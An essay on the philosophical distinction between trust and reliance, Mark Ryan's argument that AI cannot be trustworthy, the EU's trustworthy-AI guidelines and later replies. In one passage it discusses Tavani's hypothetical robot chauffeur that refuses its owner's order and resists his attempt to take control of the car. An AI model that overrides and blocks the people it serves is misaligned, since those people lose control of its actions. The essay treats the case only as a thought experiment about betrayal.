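# Trust versus reliance: the argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

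## How philosophers came to separate trust from reliance, 1986 to 2014

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can rely on artificial intelligence (AI) but cannot trust it, because an AI system has no feelings towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. He concluded that it is a mistake to call AI "trustworthy". His argument rests on a distinction between trust and reliance that philosophers had developed over roughly the previous three decades, mostly by thinking about friends, spouses, shopkeepers and swindlers.

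### Reliance

Richard Holton, whose 1994 article "Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe" became a standard text, described relying on something as planning and acting on the supposition that it will happen. Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Trust", adds that a person can rely on something while doubting that it will happen, and so knowingly take a risk.

People can rely on things as well as on other people. A sailor relies on the tide to turn when the tables predict, a commuter relies on the bus, and anyone who sits down relies on the chair. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers would deny that the sitter trusts the chair, even though the sitter depends on it and would fall if it broke. The quality in the chair that corresponds to reliance is reliability, the capacity to perform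 as expected with high probability.

In English, "trust" can mean merely "hope" or "expect". In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Zac Cogley gives the example of an airline that trusts its passengers have enjoyed their flight. He contrasts this with the statement that Othello's trust in Iago was misplaced, which describes the kind of trust that philosophers of trust want to explain.

### Goodwill and the confidence trickster

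In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in the moral philosophy she knew. She gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying, but now count on security guards to frighten poisoners off. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers and rely instead on those shoppers' fear of the guards. Baier suggests that they have stopped relying on other people's goodwill towards them. On her account, trust is reliance on that goodwill, as distinct from counting on people's habits, their fear or anger, or motives that have nothing to do with oneself. Trust often mixes with these other kinds of reliance. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

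Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Later writers turned this contrast into a test, on which it is fitting to feel disappointed when mere reliance fails and betrayed when someone breaks trust. The test concerns what it is reasonable to feel, so the many people who feel betrayed by a car that will not start are, on this view, mistaken about the car.

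Someone who depends on another's goodwill can be harmed if it fails, so Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Some readers misunderstood "accepted", and in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that she had never meant that the acceptance was a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage, or that the person who trusts must have possible betrayals in mind.

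She also proposed that trust usually has three terms: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way "however great his good will". So even in Baier's own article, a trustee (the person trusted) must understand the limits of the task, as well as have goodwill, to be trustworthy. Another of her examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust depends on goodwill. Soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust declared enemies not to shoot, and only a very loose sense of "goodwill" covers what they expect from those enemies. Baier did allow that the goodwill might be minimal. Onora O'Neill and Karen Jones later objected that people often trust strangers without presuming any goodwill.

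Holton's objection was more damaging to Baier's account. Baier had mentioned confidence tricksters as people who exploit trust, and Holton asked about the trickster's own attitude to his victim. Suppose he picks out a kind woman, invents some trouble and asks her for money. He relies on her goodwill towards him, since the scheme fails without it. If she refuses, he may be annoyed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Since he fits Baier's description of someone who trusts but does not trust the woman, reliance on goodwill cannot be sufficient for trust. Baier's phrase about accepted vulnerability does not obviously answer the objection, because the trickster is vulnerable too. The woman may call the police, and he goes ahead expecting that she won't. The example does not settle whether trust *requires* goodwill.

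Holton located the difference in the trustor's attitude. To trust someone is to rely on them from what he called, following P. F. Strawson, the participant stance, which means treating them as a person responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. People don't take this stance towards an alarm clock. The account fits the examples well, but McLeod reports that Jones and Philip Nickel object that it does not explain what would justify feeling betrayed. If someone fails by pure accident, betrayal is the wrong reaction. There may also be trust without much prospect of betrayal. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the favour, hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible in time. Writing with Jacopo Domenicucci in 2017, Holton drew back from his earlier emphasis on betrayal.

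### Being counted on, and being committed

In "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), Jones at first still included goodwill in her account of trust, but she added a condition. She defined trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will cover the matter in hand, together with an expectation that this person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the trustor's dependence on her. The added condition explains why one can expect steady kindness from someone who is kind to everybody and still not trust her. It also helps explain why trust can be unwelcome, since people who resent being trusted usually object to being counted on rather than to the high opinion of their goodwill.

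It follows that the trustee must be able to understand that someone is counting on them. Jones accordingly wrote, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She held that only things with wills can have goodwill, but she used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies.

Cogley doubts that Jones's addition rules out the trickster. His example is the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who, in Cogley's telling, has noticed that people invest more readily when he seems to need them. Madoff tells a victim that the deal will collapse without her money. He expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, but he still does not trust her. Cogley proposes that a trustor believes the other person *owes* them goodwill, at least in some area of life. On this account Madoff does not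 trust his victim, because he knows she owes him no goodwill.

Cogley also rejects Jones's claim that trust is more like hope than prediction. Jones had argued that Othello's trust blinds him to what Iago is plainly doing, as an emotion would. Cogley replies that beliefs can also distort how people read evidence, as when a good general impression of someone colours every judgement about them. A wife who stops checking on an unfaithful husband because it is wearing her out may hope for the best, but she does not yet trust him. Jones gave up her goodwill theory for a different reason. By 2012 she thought that "goodwill" was too narrow if it meant friendly feeling, and that in any broader sense it meant little more than having some positive motive.

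The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed an account of trust that doesn't depend on warm feelings. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he explained trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reason to take my interests seriously. In this sense, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Hardin had already treated trust as a matter of practical rationality in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992). In that account, people draw on past experience when deciding whether to trust, so someone with a bad early history trusts less and misses chances for mutual gain.

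McLeod's counterexample is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He passes Hardin's test because he values the relationship and looks after most of their interests in order to preserve it, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. She concludes that Hardin has described reliability. Lawrence Becker went further and argued that "cognitive" trust of this sort amounts to knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks that Becker oversimplifies considerably. McLeod's example does seem to show at least that someone can want to keep a relationship going without having the care that people look for in those they trust.

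Two later accounts no longer required the trusted person to have a particular motive. Margaret Urban Walker argued in 2006 that people who trust others expect them to act as they *should*, while people who merely rely on others expect them to act as they probably will. The trusted person may meet that expectation out of goodwill, pride in the job or fear of a penalty. Katherine Hawley pointed out that this doesn't explain when one person is entitled to expect such a thing of another.

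In 2014, Hawley approached the question through distrust, which philosophers had mostly treated as an afterthought. Distrusting something is different from not relying on it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives two examples. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be odd to say they distrust the table and unkind to say they distrust the friends. Accounts of trust based on goodwill handle this distinction badly. If trust is reliance plus an expectation of goodwill, distrust should be non-reliance plus an expectation of ill will, but people distrust the careless as well as the malicious.

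She proposes that trust and distrust both presuppose a commitment. Trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate. For example, a colleague might always bring too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and someone else might eat his leftovers. That person relies on him but has no grounds for complaint on a day when he brings the right amount. If the two have started eating together and have discussed the next day's menu, however, he owes an apology if he brings only enough for himself.

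Hawley understood commitments broadly. They may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and a person may acquire one just by holding a role. She held that to be trustworthy in some respect "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". But her account includes unspoken and unwanted commitments, which give little ground for predicting what anyone will do. Andrew Kirton has also described a case in which someone trusts others to break a commitment. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty.

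### Three families of accounts

Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. On a *rational* account, trust is a calculated prediction of what the trustee will do, and the trustee's reasons do not matter. On an *affective* account, the trustor expects the trustee to act from goodwill. On a *normative* account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what they ought to do and to answer for it if they fail. Ryan uses Baier and the early work of Jones as his models for the affective family, and he puts O'Neill and Walker in the normative family. Hawley also fits the normative family. Holton fits it more loosely, because taking the participant stance means treating the trustee as responsible. Hardin comes closest to the rational family.

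Some theories fit these categories poorly. Hardin's trustor cares about the trustee's reasons, so McLeod groups him with Baier among those who define trust by motive. She keeps a separate class for theorists who equate trusting with judging the risk to be low. Cogley's notion of owed goodwill is both affective and normative. Authors also use the labels differently. Paul Faulkner's "affective trust" depends on what the trustee ought to do, which Ryan would call normative. Baier, in *Trust*, her later Tanner lectures, doubted that one could class trust as cognitive, affective or conative (a matter of will), writing that "Trust, if it is any of these, is all three."

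Ryan describes the trustee in normative accounts as someone *motivated* by a commitment to the trustor, and the name "motivational accounts", which covers both affective and normative accounts, implies the same. The most serious difficulty is that neither Hawley nor Walker requires such a motive. On Walker's account, a clerk who handles his clients' money properly only because he fears punishment can be trustworthy, whereas on Baier's account others clearly just rely on him.

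Most of these philosophers agree that trust involves reliance but requires something more. But theorists of the low-risk kind don't try to separate the two, and Faulkner counts reliance plus a confident prediction as a genuine, if thinner, kind of trust, which can lead only to disappointment when it fails. Philosophers have not settled what else trust requires, and McLeod reports little consensus even on the form a good theory would take. Most philosophers in the field are still looking for a single factor, while a minority have given up on that and hold that "trust" names several different kinds of reliance.

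## The EU's "trustworthy AI" and Ryan's argument against it, 2018 to 2020

The phrase "trustworthy AI" became widely known through the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). The European Commission had asked the 52-member group for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. In the draft, the group made trustworthy AI its "north star", reasoning that people would get the full benefit of AI only "if they can trust the technology". It also listed other things for people to trust, such as the laws that govern AI and the way companies and public bodies manage it. The glossary defined "trustworthy AI" as AI with an "ethical purpose" that is also technically robust and reliable, but it had no entry for trust itself.

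More than 500 comments came in, and the group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, which includes being accurate and reliable and having a fallback plan
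- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, which includes audits and redress

The guidelines had no legal force. In July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist with which developers can assess their own systems.

The guidelines cover both accuracy, which is a feature of a system, and redress, which only people and organisations can offer. On page 5 they apply the standard of trustworthiness to the AI system itself and also to "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context". Ryan accepts calling the people and organisations trustworthy but objects to applying the word to the technology, as the group did while conceding that people do not usually ascribe trustworthiness to machines.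 A defender could say that "trustworthy AI" is only shorthand for systems that meet the seven requirements and come from people who deserve trust, but that reading is harder to defend because the draft refers to trusting "the technology".

### Objections before Ryan

Five weeks before the draft appeared, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that no one can trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. AI, on her description, is a set of techniques for developing software. Its only peers would be other such techniques, which do not trust anything. But Bryson does not explain what "peer" means. It cannot mean "equal", because parents can trust a teenager with the car. A particular driverless car is also not a set of techniques, even if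 engineers used such techniques to build it.

She also argues, independently of that definition, that people should not *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that others can know how likely it is to do its task and can hold the humans behind it to account. Some people think AI is too complex for this. She replies that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far more inscrutable than any software. The method is to keep records of who did what and why. After every fatal crash of a "driverless" car, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. She admits that not all AI meets this standard, so her argument describes what good engineering and regulation could achieve. Where they fall short, people may still have to depend on a system without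 the knowledge that would make trust unnecessary.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, objected from inside the expert group. Within a day of the guidelines' release he had published an op-ed in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recommended it and shared his disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that did not survive into the final text. In the extracts that make up the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger describes the guidelines as a compromise of which he is not proud, though still the best in the world on the subject. The guiding idea of trustworthy AI, however, is "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy company or government has good, robust AI, it will simply behave unethically more effectively.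 (If only humans can be untrustworthy, a company cannot be either, unless that is a way of talking about the people in it.)

Metzinger also called the phrase "a marketing narrative invented by industry", as quoted in Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022). The draft gives this some support, since it speaks of developing "a unique brand of AI" and of winning users' trust so that more people adopt the technology. That shows a commercial purpose, but not that industry invented the phrase, and Freiman could not trace its origin. A phrase with dubious origins might still make sense, so this complaint about the group can be separated, as Freiman points out, from the complaint about the concept.

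Freiman reports that Margit Sutrop used the distinction between trust and reliance to criticize the guidelines in 2019, before Ryan did. She held that trust involves two-way communication and that "reliance" better describes people's attitude to AI built for specific tasks, though she allowed that trust in human-like AI might be possible. Ryan's contribution was to examine the philosophical accounts of trust one family at a time.

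### Ryan's argument in steps

Ryan breaks trust down into five components. In the table, which adapts his own, A is the trustor, B is the trustee and X is what A trusts B to do. The last column gives his verdict on AI.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence in B to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
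| A believes B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to B's actions | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B does not do X | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| A thinks B has a particular motive | Not required | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to the relationship with A | No |

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

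1. Accounts of trust are rational, affective or normative.
2. All three require confidence, belief in competence, and vulnerability. People can have all of these in relation to AI.
3. The affective and normative accounts also require a trustee who can betray the trustor and who can act from goodwill or from a normative commitment.
4. Acting from goodwill requires feelings, which AI lacks.
5. Acting from a normative commitment requires the capacity to bear moral responsibility, which AI also lacks.
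6. AI satisfies the rational account, but that account describes reliance and not trust.
7. Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.
8. Only something that people can trust can be trustworthy. Therefore AI cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan argues only briefly for premise 2, which is the least controversial. He cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful about AI, and answers that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He treats competence mostly as an engineering problem, since chess programs that were inadequate in the early 1990s later became excellent. People are also vulnerable to AI, which can harm even those who never chose to use it.

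On goodwill, Ryan grants that engineers might program AI to have "motivational states" and to imitate emotional reactions. But he argues that the system feels nothing, so nothing matters to it, including that someone is counting on it. Affective trust requires the trustee to be moved by that reliance.

On the normative account, by contrast, the trustee must understand what the trustor expects and be free to decide whether doing it is right. Ryan imagines promising to keep a friend's secret and then learning that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Going to the police would break the friend's trust, but it would be justified. The trustee must also be someone it is appropriate to blame when things go wrong, and Ryan thinks an AI system never is.

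Some of Ryan's wording is too loose for his argument. He says that an attitude must have "many" of the five components to count as trust, and AI already has three, so his conclusion follows only if betrayal and motive are indispensable. The components also mostly describe the person who trusts. Someone who believes that a care robot is fond of her, and would feel betrayed if it neglected her, seems to have all five, even if she is wrong about the robot. The argument therefore supports the claim that nobody can *rightly* trust AI better than the claim that nobody can trust it at all. The first claim is enough for Ryan's objection to the word "trustworthy", because that word is about deserving trust.

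The more serious doubts concern premises 1 and 6. If there is a fourth kind of account of trust, showing that AI fails the affective and normative ones does not show that it cannot be trustworthy. Hawley's commitment account is the obvious candidate, and Ryan does not discuss it. He could reply that a machine cannot have commitments, but he would need a separate argument for that, and later critics have taken up the point.

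In support of premise 6, Ryan borrows two observations from Onora O'Neill. The first is that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before, so they can trust someone without a good record. The second is that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may well disagree about whether to trust that person. Both observations count against the idea that trust is always a prediction from past behaviour, but they do not rule out the thinner, predictive kind of trust that Faulkner accepts. If "trust" names several attitudes, people might have one of them towards machines.

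### The employer and the robot chauffeur

Ryan's main example against the rational account is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The example comes from Nancy Potter and resembles McLeod's. The women may find him reliable, but if they know his motive they do not trust him, and he can disappoint them without betraying them. On the rational account, trust depends only on his record, which implies that they can trust him. Ryan thinks this shows that the account wrongly leaves out motive.

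The example creates a problem for Ryan's own classification, though. He counts Walker among the normative theorists, but she allows fear of a penalty as a motive, so the employer could be trustworthy by her standard. The women could also arguably feel more than disappointment. If he began to harass them, they could justly resent it, because he owes them decent treatment and can answer for withholding it, whereas a computer that fails to start owes nobody anything. The employer's case therefore shows that motive matters to some kinds of trust, but the case is a poor guide to trust in machines.

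Ryan separates betrayal from disappointment using the examples of a computer that will not turn on, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. He thinks these may disappoint people but not betray them. Unlike the computer and the lift, the dog presumably has feelings, perhaps even affection for its owner. If it still cannot betray anyone, the reason must be that it is not responsible for what it does, and Ryan does say that only full moral agents can betray. Applying his betrayal test to AI therefore already assumes that AI lacks moral responsibility, so the test is not independent evidence against trusting AI.

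Ryan's other extended case comes from Tavani's *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* (2015). Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot", installed to put him at ease. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to act otherwise. Ryan concludes that the trust was misplaced and that disappointment is the most Tavani can justly feel.

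Tavani himself, however, concludes that humans and artificial agents can have trust relationships, and he distinguishes several levels of trust. The case may not be a good test of either view. A human chauffeur who refused to run the light for the passengers' safety would not have betrayed anyone either. He would have done his job, perhaps too rigidly. A robot that abandoned its passengers would be a better example, because it would be more comparable to a disloyal human.

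### Objections that Ryan answers

Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the expert group, had argued that robots that fail the usual criteria for trust can still take part in "virtual trust" or "quasi trust", because they appear to people as social others. Ryan reads him as saying that trust depends on whether the trustor *believes* the machine is something to trust. Ryan replies that people can say they trust a machine, but that this trust is misplaced and may mislead them about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it.

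That answers the claim that quasi-trust is enough to make AI trustworthy, but it does not show that the attitude is unreal, since people do misplace trust in swindlers. Ryan also assigns quasi-trust to the rational account, which seems wrong because seeing a robot as a companion is unlike calculating the odds that it will work.

Jeff Buechner and Tavani make a different proposal, starting with Walker's idea that people often trust a whole zone of activity, such as a city or a hospital, without singling out anyone in it. They suggest that such a zone can include artificial agents. One of their examples is an eBay auction. Ryan answers that buyers trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud but only rely on the website and its recommendation algorithms to work, so combining the two attitudes in one transaction does not turn reliance on an algorithm into trust.

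Buechner and Tavani also describe a passenger who gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if her attitude is towards the airline as a whole, there is no reason to single out the software as something she trusts. If trusting an organisation instead means trusting each of its members, the software can't be trusted, for the reasons he has already given. This reply works against treating AI as a separate object of trust. But a company has no feelings of its own, so if people can trust the company itself, as some philosophers think, then trust does not require feelings, and Ryan's case against AI has to rest on responsibility. Ryan describes both views of organisations without choosing between them.

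The last objection concerns responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that traditional ways of assigning responsibility break down for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what they do. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for their behavior. Ryan finds the second option intolerable as policy. If a highly automated car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making system, Ryan argues, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car was autonomous. Companies must answer for their products even when these behave in ways nobody designed, and even if this makes companies more cautious and slows development.

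This is a good reason to make companies liable, though it less clearly answers Matthias, who doubts that anyone has enough control to be fairly blamed. The law can require a company to pay for harm it could not have prevented, without showing that it was at fault. But Ryan's conclusion about trust does not depend on this dispute, because if there is a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible, including the machine.

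### Scope, harms and remedy

Ryan limits his thesis to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, because the expert group was concerned with these systems and because he considered AI with general human-like abilities still speculative. But his argument rests on AI's lack of feelings and responsibility, which has little to do with how many tasks a system can perform. A system that could do almost anything might still lack both, and he leaves open whether it would.

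Ryan's thesis is usually summarized as the claim that calling AI trustworthy is a category error, like calling a number green. The term "category error" does not occur in the main text of his paper, but it fits much of his argument. He insists that something must be capable of being trusted before it can be worthy of trust, and he does not conclude that people should *distrust* AI. The term fits less well with his phrase "misplaced trust", which he takes from O'Neill, who uses it for trust in deceivers. Deceivers are the right kind of thing to trust but do not deserve it.

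Ryan believes that the phrase "trustworthy AI" does harm because it undermines the value of trust between people, encourages them to see AI as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. He says most about responsibility, citing Bryson's warning that when we hold an artefact responsible for what we designed it to do, we disown our part in the design. He cites no study that tests any of these three predictions. The guidelines themselves require accountability from organisations, as Ryan acknowledges by quoting them. So if the phrase lets companies escape blame, it does so despite what the guidelines say.

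Ryan recommends saying "reliable AI" instead, or dropping the adjective, and putting more effort into making organisations and the people in them trustworthy. "Reliable" covers less than "trustworthy" does in the guidelines, where reliability is one part of one requirement out of seven. A system that screens job applicants could be perfectly reliable and still discriminate against women every time. Ryan can answer that we should demand fairness from the employer who uses the system. Guidelines rewritten his way would then have to state such demands separately, because the word "reliable" does not include them.

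## Replies to Ryan and new versions of his argument, 2020 to 2026

Dermatologists can use deep-learning software to tell cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) notes that such classifiers match and often outperform human specialists in tests, but that some do significantly worse on dark skin. Suppose a doctor uses one to decide which patients need a biopsy. On Ryan's view, she can rely on the software but cannot trust it, and should instead place her trust in the people who built it and the hospital that uses it. Critics have since attacked several steps of his argument, and other philosophers have argued for his conclusion in a different way.

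### Obligations without feelings

Ryan assumed that trust requires goodwill or a responsible commitment. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, require neither and define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, whatever one's motive. Someone is maximally trustworthy at a task if this disposition is as strong as it could be, and less trustworthy the further they fall short. How close to the maximum they must be to count as trustworthy depends on the context in which people use the word.

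Simion and Kelp argue that a machine gets its obligations from its functions, in the sense in which a heart ought to pump blood. A *design function* comes from what the designer intended. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. For example, people still make knives partly because earlier knives cut well and benefited their users. If the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a diagnostic system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designers planned, but people keep making diagnostic systems because they find tumours, so this one fails an obligation and is less trustworthy than an ordinary one. Simion and Kelp doubt that Hawley's commitment account can explain this, since a machine's commitments would presumably come from its design.

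On this account, the skin-cancer classifier is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to find skin cancers, and its failures on dark skin ought to count against it even if its designers never aimed for better results there. But the history of such classifiers may not support that verdict. If hospitals kept buying ones that worked mainly on pale skin, their success on pale skin may explain why they still exist. Simion and Kelp could describe the function more broadly, as finding skin cancer in anyone who has it, but they give no rule for choosing between that description and the narrower one.

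Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a different problem. The theory suits diagnostic systems because their function is to represent the world accurately, but many systems have practical functions. YouTube's recommender system, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, so it sometimes recommends conspiracy theories. If practical functions count, a recommender that performs its function perfectly is maximally trustworthy, which Carter finds unacceptable. Counting only representational functions avoids this result, but then most AI fails to qualify as trustworthy, and AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes useful code, is no more trustworthy than the recommender.

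Kelp and Simion accept in their reply, *Trustworthy AI* (2024), that practical functions count. They say the recommender can be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as someone who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders can be a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms affect whether and how people should use the recommender, but not how trustworthy it is.

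The reply is consistent, but it undercuts their 2023 claim that their theory explains why official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI include safety and justice. If a system can be trustworthy while doing harm, justice is required only where it serves the system's function. But the European expert group wanted the word "trustworthy" to exclude harmful systems.

Another critic, Fei Song, objected that the theory implies machines can betray people. Kelp and Simion are not sure that this implication is wrong. They suggest that people are betrayed when they don't get something they were entitled to expect because a norm required it, and that functions supply norms for machines. However, a heart's function also supplies norms, and nobody can blame a heart for breaking them. Ryan's argument concerns norms that make someone answerable, and a theory of functions doesn't show that any norms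 of that kind apply to machines.

They also argue that a theory of trustworthiness *should* allow for trustworthy AI, because some systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and people may refuse to rely on what they do not trust. That is a reason to want patients to accept good diagnoses, but it does not show what trust is. Patients might accept the classifier's results because they trust the doctor. Song's proposal is similar: people can trust a whole network if its human members are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can be systematically racist even when every part works well and everyone in it means well. A clinic would come close to this if its doctors were kind but its classifier's excellent average score came mostly from results on pale-skinned patients.

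### One concept of trust or two

Zanotti and colleagues question a different assumption, that trust in AI must be modelled on trust in people. They argue that the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the European guidelines lets people demand more than good performance. The diagnostic classifier may have done very well in testing only because the test images included too few patients with dark skin. It is so opaque that reconstructing how it reached a diagnosis is practically impossible. If the diagnosis is wrong, someone has to decide who is responsible. "Reliability", they argue, does not cover all these concerns.

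They therefore propose two concepts of trust that share three elements. In both, the trustee must be reliable, something more than reliability is required, and that extra factor must give a vulnerable trustor some guarantee. When a colleague named Jessie holds a rickety ladder, the guarantee comes from Jessie's moral obligation not to let the climber fall. For the classifier, the guarantee comes from values and constraints that people have built in, together with human oversight. The classifier needs no motives, so calling it trustworthy is no longer a category error.

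This avoids Ryan's argument, but the two guarantees are less alike than the proposal suggests. Jessie has the obligation that reassures the climber, whereas the obligations behind the classifier belong to its developers and the hospital, whom Ryan already wants us to trust. Zanotti and colleagues consider extending "reliance" to cover ethical requirements instead, but reject this partly because they think risk and vulnerability belong with trust. Yet anyone who jumps with a parachute is vulnerable too. They reply that AI differs from most artefacts because it is opaque and works with little human guidance, so there is no need for a separate concept of trust in thermostats.

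Ryan gave little reason for treating trust between people as the standard. Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, supplies one based on what trust does for us. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that trust helps people manage the vulnerability of depending on others. Trusting someone lets them know that we are counting on them, which gives a trustworthy person an extra reason to act. Expecting a car not to break down, by contrast, does nothing to prevent a breakdown. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al adds that YouTube's algorithm will not give better recommendations because someone trusts it.

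On Pepijn Al's account, a doctor relies on an image classifier rather than trusts it, because it gives an image the same score however much she depends on it. A colleague asked for a second opinion may take more care if the doctor mentions that a frightened patient is waiting for it.

This improves on Ryan's version in one respect. Ryan left it unclear how people could trust a company or a hospital, which has no feelings of its own. Pepijn Al says that an institution can respond to trust through the people in it, and that a dog can respond too. On this account, a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care. But perfect care would do more than anything else to reduce a patient's vulnerability. If the purpose of trust is to reduce vulnerability, responsiveness looks like one good way to do that, and it is less clear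 why trust should require it.

Philosophers also disagree about what trust is for. C. Thi Nguyen holds that trusting something means relying on it without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope. In his view, this kind of trust lets people make both other people and things part of their own agency.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks whether it would be better for people to have a concept of trust that covers machines or one that does not. He finds neither clearly better, so long as everyone uses the same concept and knows what it means. Problems could arise if people called machines trustworthy in a thin sense while still expecting of them what they expect of a person. Ryan and Pepijn Al both fear that this would obscure companies' responsibility. Viehoff doubts that the confusion is common, citing work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought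 they could judge AI in terms of trust were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. This is some evidence against Ryan's prediction, although companies might still call AI trustworthy to deflect blame.

Viehoff also sees a drawback in refusing the word "trust". If trusting a machine is a category error, so is distrusting one. A patient with dark skin could decline to rely on the classifier, if the hospital gave her the choice, but she could not correctly say she distrusted it. Viehoff thinks that distrust, with its anger and resentment, may be useful even when those feelings do not strictly fit a machine, because it can press designers to meet higher standards. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) likewise calls for a notion of "healthy distrust" in AI research and practice.

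Ryan could answer that the patient should distrust the manufacturer, and that "inaccurate on dark skin" is a more useful complaint than "untrustworthy". This answer works well if she knows what is wrong and who is to blame. Often she will know neither, and then general distrust may be the best she can do. Viehoff concedes that the balance of benefit and harm is partly an empirical question, which he does not settle.

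### Trust as a property of reliance

Ryan dismissed the rational account of trust, arguing that it only describes reliance. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) agrees that reliance is the basic relation, but treats every case of reliance as involving trust to some degree. The less someone monitors a system while relying on it, the more they trust it. Trust also rises with what they expect to gain, which depends on how confident they are that the system will succeed. Mariarosaria Taddeo had already modelled the link between trust and monitoring, and Michele Loi and colleagues later added expected gain.

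Ferrario's contribution is to derive this view from three things people expect when they rely on AI. Reliance should be *appropriate*, meaning users follow correct outputs and overrule incorrect ones. It should be *efficient*, without wasted time or effort. It should also be *calibrated*, based on what the system can actually do.

The main example is Bob, a lung doctor who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He relies on it as appropriately as his colleagues do, but less efficiently, because he keeps rereading the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface for inspecting the system. He therefore trusts it less than they do. Likewise, if two dermatologists made equally good decisions with the skin-cancer classifier, the one who spent half an hour checking each result would trust it less. If the other had stopped checking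 after a run of successes on pale skin, she would trust it a great deal, but her reliance on it for patients with dark skin would be badly calibrated.

A hospital could measure this kind of trust, unlike goodwill, but Ferrario admits that the quantitative model still needs systematic testing. The account also implies that "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust". Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his walks, would then have trusted him, especially once they stopped checking, although Baier denied that they did.

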